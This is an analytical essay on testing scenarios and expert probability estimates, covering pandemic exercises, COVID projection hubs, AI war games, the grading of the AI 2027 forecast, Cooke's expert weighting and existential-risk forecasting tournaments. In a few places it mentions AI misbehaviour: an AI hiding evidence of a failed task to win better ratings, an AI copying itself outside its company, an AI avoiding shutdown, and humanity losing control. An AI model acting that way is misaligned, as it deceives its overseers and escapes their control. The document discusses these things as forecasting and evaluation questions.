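Working backwards from a failure produces a list of dangers, but an entry such as "a new virus arrives from abroad" is too vague to prepare for. A hospital manager needs to know how fast patients would arrive, how many would need oxygen and how many nurses would be off sick. A scenario describes a possible course of events in that kind of detail. Pandemic planners had written many scenarios before 2020, and Covid-19 showed what those scenarios had missed.

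Planners use some scenarios to rehearse decisions and others as conditions for a projection, such as "if half the population is vaccinated, we expect 2,000 deaths a week". A rehearsal succeeds if people respond better afterwards, even if the scenario never happens. The vaccination projection succeeds if weekly deaths are close to 2,000 when half the population is vaccinated.

### Where scenarios come from

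The simplest source for a scenario is a past event. A planner can scale the 1918 influenza up to today's population and get plausible numbers for illness and absence from work. But the scenario also has the peculiarities of the event it is based on. Britain's health department based its scenario for new diseases other than influenza on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, so it planned for a virus that didn't spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

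Planners can also combine factors systematically. For example, they can list five features of a virus, such as how it spreads and whom it kills, and give each feature three possible values, which makes 243 combinations. Some are impossible, but others may be dangers nobody had considered. These combinations leave out any feature the planners didn't list, and someone still has to choose a few to prepare for.

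A computer simulation can generate thousands of epidemics and show when each would peak, but it varies only what its equations contain. If those equations don't let people change their habits, people won't stay at home in any of the simulated epidemics before the government tells them to.

Experts can write a narrative that includes the politics and mistakes that equations omit. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, one period at a time. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. Writing the periods in order helps keep each step consistent with the one before. However, a narrative follows only one or two of the many possible paths, and a good story can seem likelier than it is.

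### Why detail is persuasive

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14 percent, and the second group's averaged 0.47 percent.

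These answers can't both be right, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

The invasion made the story more convincing by giving the two countries a reason to break off relations. A scenario with ten details, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has only an 11 percent chance of coming true in full.

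Planners still need enough detail to rehearse a response, but they should choose details that would change the response. For example, a pandemic scenario for hospitals should specify whether people spread the virus before they have symptoms, while the country where it starts hardly matters.

### What the exercises before 2020 found

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 representatives from government departments, health services and other British bodies. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the exercise found that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of the lessons concerned how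 much support hospitals would need from the social care system if they freed beds by moving patients into it. But because the scenario started in week seven, participants could not practice stopping the virus early.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid, is caused by a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before. They asked for a briefing on its experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but officials completed neither. Nobody in the responsible bodies considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

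In August 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The draft report, which *The New York Times* published in March 2020, described confusion over which agency was in charge and too little domestic capacity to make protective equipment. Both problems hampered the response to Covid.

Event 201 followed in October 2019, organized by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In its scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months, more than four times the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The scenario included false information and disrupted trade, but it ruled out a vaccine in the first year, whereas vaccination against Covid began in December 2020.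 The organizers said afterwards that the exercise was not a prediction. Choosing a coronavirus is weak evidence of foresight, because planners who run many exercises with different viruses will eventually pick the right family.

These exercises did better at finding weaknesses that would matter in almost any pandemic, such as shortages of beds and equipment.

### Britain's missing scenario

Britain's national risk assessments had two "reasonable worst-case scenarios" for infectious disease. Hallett compares the deaths they assumed.

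| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, far fewer than in the influenza scenario and far more than in the 2019 scenario for other diseases. The influenza scenario left out any measures to limit the spread, so planners concentrated on coping with illness and death. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario led Britain to prepare to slow an epidemic too large for its small teams of contact tracers.

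Hallett accepts that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, as experts across the Western world had advised. The error was to treat influenza as representative of every other pandemic. Hallett rejects several witnesses' description of Covid as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses were dangerous.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that her staff didn't have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. That is a reasonable objection to preparing for every possible virus, but planners could have added one scenario, for a new virus that spread like influenza and had no vaccine or drug. That scenario would have required mass testing and isolation, which the existing ones did not. The Royal Academy of Engineering later recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk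 and giving likelihood less weight when setting priorities.

The assessments also left out the effects of the response. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown had partly caused a 25 percent fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and that nobody had fully assessed this risk beforehand.

A better scenario alone might not have led to better preparation. In February 2017, after Cygnus, a committee of ministers agreed to look at keeping non-essential workers at home and to plan for pandemics with different characteristics. The work plan drawn up two months later included neither. The committee never met again, and the board responsible for the plan went a year without meeting before November 2019. A validator should therefore check whether anyone acted on an exercise's recommendations, as well as whether its scenario was good.

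### What Exercise Pegasus changed

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, corrected several of these faults. Its scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a government statement republished by the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main days, in September and October, covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage once it had spread. Cygnus had skipped the first two stages.

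Local responders also had more influence. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, had taken part in Cygnus. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 forums gave feedback in a smaller exercise called Solaris, and that the organizers planned to use that feedback to design the Pegasus scenario.

The early findings informed a new pandemic strategy. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the new strategy replaces the 2011 influenza strategy and is backed by about £1 billion of investment. National Health Executive lists stronger services for mass testing and contact tracing among the plans.

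Pegasus still used only one disease. The government expects the lessons to apply to other diseases, including those that spread in other ways, but it had assumed much the same about influenza. It could check this cheaply by testing the revised plans in a few short desk exercises with different viruses. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and a public report in the winter.

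### Do exercises improve the response?

South Korea offers the most encouraging example. Reuters reported in March 2020 that its disease control agency had held a tabletop exercise in December 2019 about a family who developed an unexplained pneumonia after a trip to China. The experts worked out how to test for an unknown coronavirus, and they used that method when Covid appeared weeks later. But South Korea had also built up laboratories and isolation rooms after its 2015 MERS outbreak, so the exercise may have contributed only a small part of its success.

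A comparison within one country would be more informative. Researchers could compare the early 2020 performance of the eight local forums that took part in Cygnus with that of the 34 that didn't. The eight may have been better organized to begin with, so choosing participants by lottery would be the fairest method for future exercises. Organizers could also time a task, such as setting up a testing site, before an exercise and again, without warning, a year later.

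*The Futility of Stress Testing for Unprecedented Scenarios* (Hughes, 2021) argues that such scenarios are of little use for estimating how an unprecedented event would affect a bank. Hughes, a risk modeler, admits to having wrongly expected in early 2020 that Western governments would never impose strict lockdowns, that share prices would take years to recover, and that many borrowers would default. A prediction that the effect on banks would be small would have seemed ridiculous at the time, but it would have been roughly right. Hughes says nobody can tell a reasonable projection from a foolish one without comparable past events.

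Scenarios are often defended as training for decisions, which doesn't require them to forecast anything. This defence works well for Cygnus, because a shortage of hospital beds is worth fixing whatever virus comes next. It doesn't work for a bank's estimate of its losses, which is useful only if the number is about right. The defence can also become an excuse, since an exercise that makes no predictions can never be wrong. Organizers who say that an exercise trains decisions should specify in advance which decisions ought to improve and how they will measure the improvement.

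### Testing a preparedness score

Analysts can also check whether countries that looked well prepared did better. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, but both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19.

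Early studies found that the index's scores had little predictive value. Abbey and colleagues (2020) concluded that the scores did not predict how well wealthy countries responded to Covid. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected Covid or how many people died.

These comparisons used reported deaths, which depend heavily on the age of a population and how well a country counts its dead. If Covid killed 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of everyone else, a country where more of the infected were over 65 would have more deaths from the same number of infections.

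| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share infected | 20% | 40% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 216 | 118 |
| Share of deaths recorded | All | A quarter |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 | 216 | 30 |

Country A has kept infections to half of Country B's level, yet it records about seven times as many deaths per person. Countries that score well on preparedness tend to have older populations and keep better records, so comparing reported deaths can make good preparation look useless or even harmful.

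Ledesma and colleagues (2023, *BMJ Global Health*) used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that countries failed to report as Covid. By this measure, countries with higher scores had lower mortality on average, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

The adjustments make sense, because Covid was so much deadlier for old people. But the researchers made them after others had published disappointing results, and some of the researchers had helped develop the index. The association also doesn't prove that preparation saved lives, since rich countries score higher and have other advantages. The index's developers could make the next test more convincing by publishing the outcome measure and adjustments before another pandemic. Even if scores matched outcomes well on average, the index could still mislead about a single country, as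 the American result shows.

### Separating a wrong scenario from a wrong model

Projections give analysts more to score than a single ranking does. From December 2020 the US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. Each round normally had four scenarios, combining two settings of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious new variant. According to Penn State's *Many models are better than one for COVID-19 scenario projections, study finds* (2023), the projections informed decisions about vaccines for children and booster shots.

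As with stress tests and climate projections, errors can come from the scenario or the model. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for Informing Pandemic Response*, separated these errors by checking how long each scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality.

The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. During those periods, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model's, and the share of outcomes that fell inside its intervals was near the target, which for 95 percent intervals is 95 percent.

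The Hub combined the models by averaging their probabilities, which preserved their disagreements. Suppose one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and another projects 5,000 to 6,000. Averaging their probabilities gives a range from about 1,000 to 6,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges would instead give 3,000 to 4,000, which is unlikely under either model.

A single overall score would not show whether the errors came from the epidemic model or from the scenario's assumptions. If a one-year projection has 95 percent coverage for the 22 weeks when its assumptions hold and 40 percent for the remaining 30, its overall coverage is 63 percent. Someone who saw only that figure might try to improve the model, when the greater need was for new scenarios every few months. Both kinds of error still matter to planners, however, and good coverage under valid assumptions is of limited use to them if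 a decision has to last a year.

Modelers can excuse a bad projection by declaring its scenario invalid, so they should set the limits of validity beforehand. For example, they could count a scenario as valid only while actual vaccination stays within five percentage points of the assumed rate. Howerton and colleagues evaluated nearly 1.8 million projections, but these amount to far fewer independent tests because neighboring states went through the same waves at about the same time.

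Scoring also can't fully test a prediction of a policy's effect. Officials choosing whether to vaccinate children want to know the difference between two scenarios, but they will see the outcome of only one. The same is true of a decision to delay an AI release.

AI forecasters could set up their projections the same way. They might combine fast or slow growth in computing power with strict or weak safeguards, and project the number of serious cyberattacks in each of the four scenarios. Two years later, they could score the projection from the scenario whose conditions were closest to what happened. If none was close, the scenarios were too narrow, and the models would need a separate test.

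### War games about AI

Other AI scenarios are closer to Cygnus than to the Hub. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, players act as governments and AI companies while AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races between players were destabilizing, international agreements emerged but were often fragile, and cybersecurity played a crucial role.

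Playing forty-three games does not fully solve the problem of having a single history, because the games share a set of rules that the designers wrote, and these rules help determine how often a race ends badly. If players usually do badly when they race, that may reflect something about AI or only the way the game was designed.

Researchers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could let players verify one another's computing power in a randomly chosen half of the games, then compare how many agreements survive in each half. This would show how the rule affects these players in this game. To support a claim about real governments, the result should also hold in games built by other designers and with players who have held the government jobs being simulated.

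The games need a different test when they serve as rehearsals. A government could take officials through an incident in which an AI system copies itself outside a company, and record how long they take to find out who has the authority to shut down a data center. Running a different incident a year later would show whether they had become faster. As with Cygnus, someone would also have to make sure that the government fixed the problems it found.

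### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score because it contains dated predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trends, war games and expert feedback, and stated that their goal was predictive accuracy. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, explains in an AXRP interview (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. The scenario has two endings, and humanity loses control in the worse one.

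The team's organization, the AI Futures Project, graded the first year itself. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When a leading company would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
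| Leading US company's advantage | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The graders turned each numerical result into a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. The SWE-bench score started at 72 percent and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, a pace of about 0.2. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

That figure depends on how the graders averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders therefore averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The graders had a good reason for their choice, but the choice would be more convincing if they had made it before seeing the results.

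In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It had dropped some of the earlier predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. The least accurate numerical prediction was about public attention to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the graders saw no sign of this.

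This was the latest full grading, but newer evidence soon made its estimate of pace out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance. The estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even so, it led every member of the team to expect AI systems that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

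A constant pace is a poor summary of a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, because a company can be behind schedule for a year and then catch up within months. The team's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and earlier again in November.

It is also unclear what pace would have counted as a failure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case. On that reading, the writers expected events to move more slowly than the scenario, so a pace of 65 percent counts little against them. But a forecaster who publishes only a fast case can claim success if it happens and, if it doesn't, say it was only meant as a fast case. Publishing several scenarios together, as the Hub does, makes this harder.

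### From early hits to late catastrophes

The predictions people can grade so far are mostly about benchmarks, money and computing power. The same is true of Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier predictions in *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks several of his early claims right or wrong but lists the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "pending".

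Early hits can still be evidence about later steps, but only through beliefs that the two have in common. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to fast AI progress and 80 percent to slow progress, and thinks catastrophe has a 10 percent chance if progress is fast and 1 percent if it is slow. The total risk is 2.8 percent. Now suppose a scenario's early predictions come true, which was 60 percent likely with fast progress and 10 percent likely with slow. The chance of fast progress rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the total risk to

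0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

The early hits have more than doubled the estimated risk, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But they haven't tested the estimated 10 percent chance of catastrophe after fast progress at all. Two people could agree on every benchmark score through 2027 while one put that chance at 1 percent and the other at 50, and the record would fit both views equally well.

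Kokotajlo's good forecasting record is some reason to trust him on later steps too. Alexander describes Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. But forecasting how capable AI will become is a different skill from forecasting whether people can control it, and he has been scored much less on the second.

Some of the scenario's early predictions bear more directly on the catastrophe than others. It describes an AI system that hides evidence of having failed a task in order to get better ratings, and investigators can look for such behavior now. Predictions like this should count for more than predictions about revenue in judging the darker ending, provided that people who expect AI to remain under control would have predicted something different. Those people would have to write their own dated scenario to show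 whether they would. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives to theirs. The first useful test between two such scenarios would come on the first date for which they predict different behavior from AI systems.

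## Eliciting expert probabilities and testing the experts

Scenarios can omit probabilities, but estimating a total risk requires them. For an event with no record, they have to come from people's judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to express their judgments as numbers and then combining those numbers. Organizers can test the experts with seed questions, whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. But it may never be possible to check the experts' probabilities for the catastrophe itself, so a validator has to decide how much a good score on the seed questions should raise confidence in those probabilities.

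### From a question to a combined estimate

Organizers start by choosing the experts. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record on short-run questions, are one substitute, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI system would help with one technical step of an attack.

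The organizers then write questions that can be resolved, meaning that two people who know the facts would agree on the answer. This is easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and asked panelists what share of them would later say that AI progress had matched each of several scenarios. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panelist who was sure that a quarter of the others would choose the fastest scenario would have answered 25 percent, even if she saw almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after readers objected.

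Next, the experts give ranges. Hemming and colleagues describe one method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in a 2018 guide. Each expert states the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. Analysts then stretch or shrink the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40 and she is 60 percent confident in a range from 30 to 60. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 25 to 70. This scaling is only a convenience, since the width of her range may not grow in proportion to her confidence.

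The experts see one another's answers without names, discuss their reasons, and revise their estimates in private. The discussion should clear up misreadings and let the experts share evidence, but they don't have to agree at the end. Murray and colleagues used this protocol for SaferAI's ransomware study.

The rule for combining the experts' answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. If three experts put a risk at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, the mean is about 7 percent and the median is 1 percent. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the median would still be 1 percent if that estimate were 2 percent. Organizers should choose the rule before they see the answers.

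### Cooke's classical model

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance on seed questions. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in these bins 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time, respectively, in the long run.

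Call those ideal shares p, and the shares observed over N seed questions s. The distance between them is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ > 2N × I(s, p))

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least this far from the ideal. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

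Suppose an expert's 90 percent ranges miss the truth on four of ten questions, twice on each side, and the other six answers split evenly around the median. Then s is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), and

I = 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.311

so 2N × I is about 6.2 and C is about 0.10. The expert passes the common cutoff of 0.05, although her ranges contained the truth only 60 percent of the time. With the same miss rate on 20 questions, C falls to about 0.006 and she fails. As with the banks' trading losses, a short record lets a poor forecaster pass.

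Counting her misses would have revealed her overconfidence, because a calibrated expert has only about a 1.3 percent chance of missing four or more questions out of ten. Cooke's score is less sensitive to overconfidence because it tests for every kind of departure from the ideal shares at once, and the chi-square approximation is rough for ten questions. A validator can easily count misses in addition to computing Cooke's score.

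Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, it compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of that range in bin i. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times average information, and is zero if calibration is below the cutoff.

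| Expert | Misses in 10 | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 76% |
| Narrower ranges | 4 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 24% |
| Very narrow ranges | 6 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0 |

Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less, so experts can't gain much weight by pretending to be certain.

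### Do the weights help on new questions?

Weights usually look good on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when scored on the same seed questions that set the weights. For an out-of-sample test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 percent of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be less than 1 in 1,000.

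But performance weighting scored higher on Colson and Cooke's index, which multiplies calibration by information, because it was more informative. On the held-out questions, its information score was about twice that of equal weighting, while its calibration score was only about 75 percent as high. Someone planning for a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges from equal weighting, because a surprise could do far more harm than excess caution.

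The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage of performance weighting was not reliable out of sample. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing one. Cooke replied that this method is biased against performance weighting. The expert who missed four of ten questions is an example. Her calibration score on the remaining nine rises from 0.10 to 0.27 when the analyst leaves out a question she missed and falls to 0.06 when the analyst leaves out one she got right, so she gets more weight on the questions where she was wrong.

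Cooke's reply is convincing, and holding out a fifth of the questions reduces the bias without removing it. A more serious limitation is that the held-out questions are also seed questions. The test shows that the weights carry over to more questions of the same kind, but the organizers want answers to questions that nobody can check yet.

### Seed questions close to the target

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea level, and used Cooke's model to weight the experts. The gap between the seed questions and the target question is fairly small, because the seed questions came from the experts' own field and tested knowledge of the same ice and physics.

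| Warming | Median rise by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Adding the expansion of warmer water and the melting of glaciers elsewhere raised the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise under 5°C of warming above two meters. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider a rise of that size. They also found that allowing for links between the processes raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent, so a model that wrongly assumes independence can give estimates that are too low even if its experts are well calibrated.

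Even here, the seed questions provide the least evidence about the experts' 95th percentiles, which matter most to planners, because the truth should exceed a calibrated expert's 95th percentile on only one question in 20. The questions also concern ice sheets that have not yet collapsed. A glaciologist may be well calibrated about measured ice loss without knowing when part of Antarctica would become unstable. This matters more for 2200, when the 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level under 5°C of warming reaches 7.5 meters.

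### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Seed questions for human extinction can't resemble the target question nearly as closely. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

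The organizers couldn't reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the judgments of other skilled forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes this method for questions that are hard to score objectively. The method encourages people to take other views seriously, but it can't detect a mistake that most of the forecasters share.

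The two groups' median forecasts for AI differed widely. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, because no result would arrive soon enough to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

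Experts who disagree only about the distant future are hard to test, because their near-term forecasts will score alike. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people worked together to find questions whose early answers would change the two sides' estimates differently. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

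### Scoring the short-run questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
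| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results largely reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be correct only if the results were independent.

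Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

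Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. A validator should always include such rules in the comparison, because an expert who is less accurate than they are has added nothing on those questions.

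The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link would probably have shown up. A weaker one could easily have gone undetected, because 38 questions are a rough measure of skill. If lasting skill accounted for a third of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as only 0.14. So far, accuracy gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk.

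### What newer panels expect

LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for a world where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans. The overall estimates come from the same survey.

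| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Overall | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A validator can check such answers for consistency, because an overall risk has to be a weighted average of the risks in each possible scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the figures for 2030 and 2050 would imply about a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, and those for 2100 about 38 percent. These percentages could differ without a mistake, because progress could also fall between slow and rapid, and medians don't combine exactly. The check is more useful on one person's answers, where a large mismatch would be a mistake.

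Superforecasters no longer appear more skeptical than experts on every question about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent. In the previous survey wave, both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that agreement occurs, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The paper also reports that since 2025 superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had.

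Forecasts of AI progress still lag behind events. In that survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would complete tasks that take a person 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many such forecasts with what happened and finds that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

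The errors haven't all been in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so short-run scores can help test views about when powerful AI will arrive, though they have not yet helped test views about extinction.

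Expert panels are hard to compare because they use the same words for different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. They thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce the risks. According to the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. LEAP's much lower estimate, 0.3 percent by 2030, is for a catastrophe that would kill about 800 million people.

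Differences in definition may not fully explain the gap between the two groups' estimates. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened by then, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16 percent chance of any such event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave more than 10 percent to each of 18 types of risk. Part of the remaining difference may come from the Delphi study's assumption that nobody acts.

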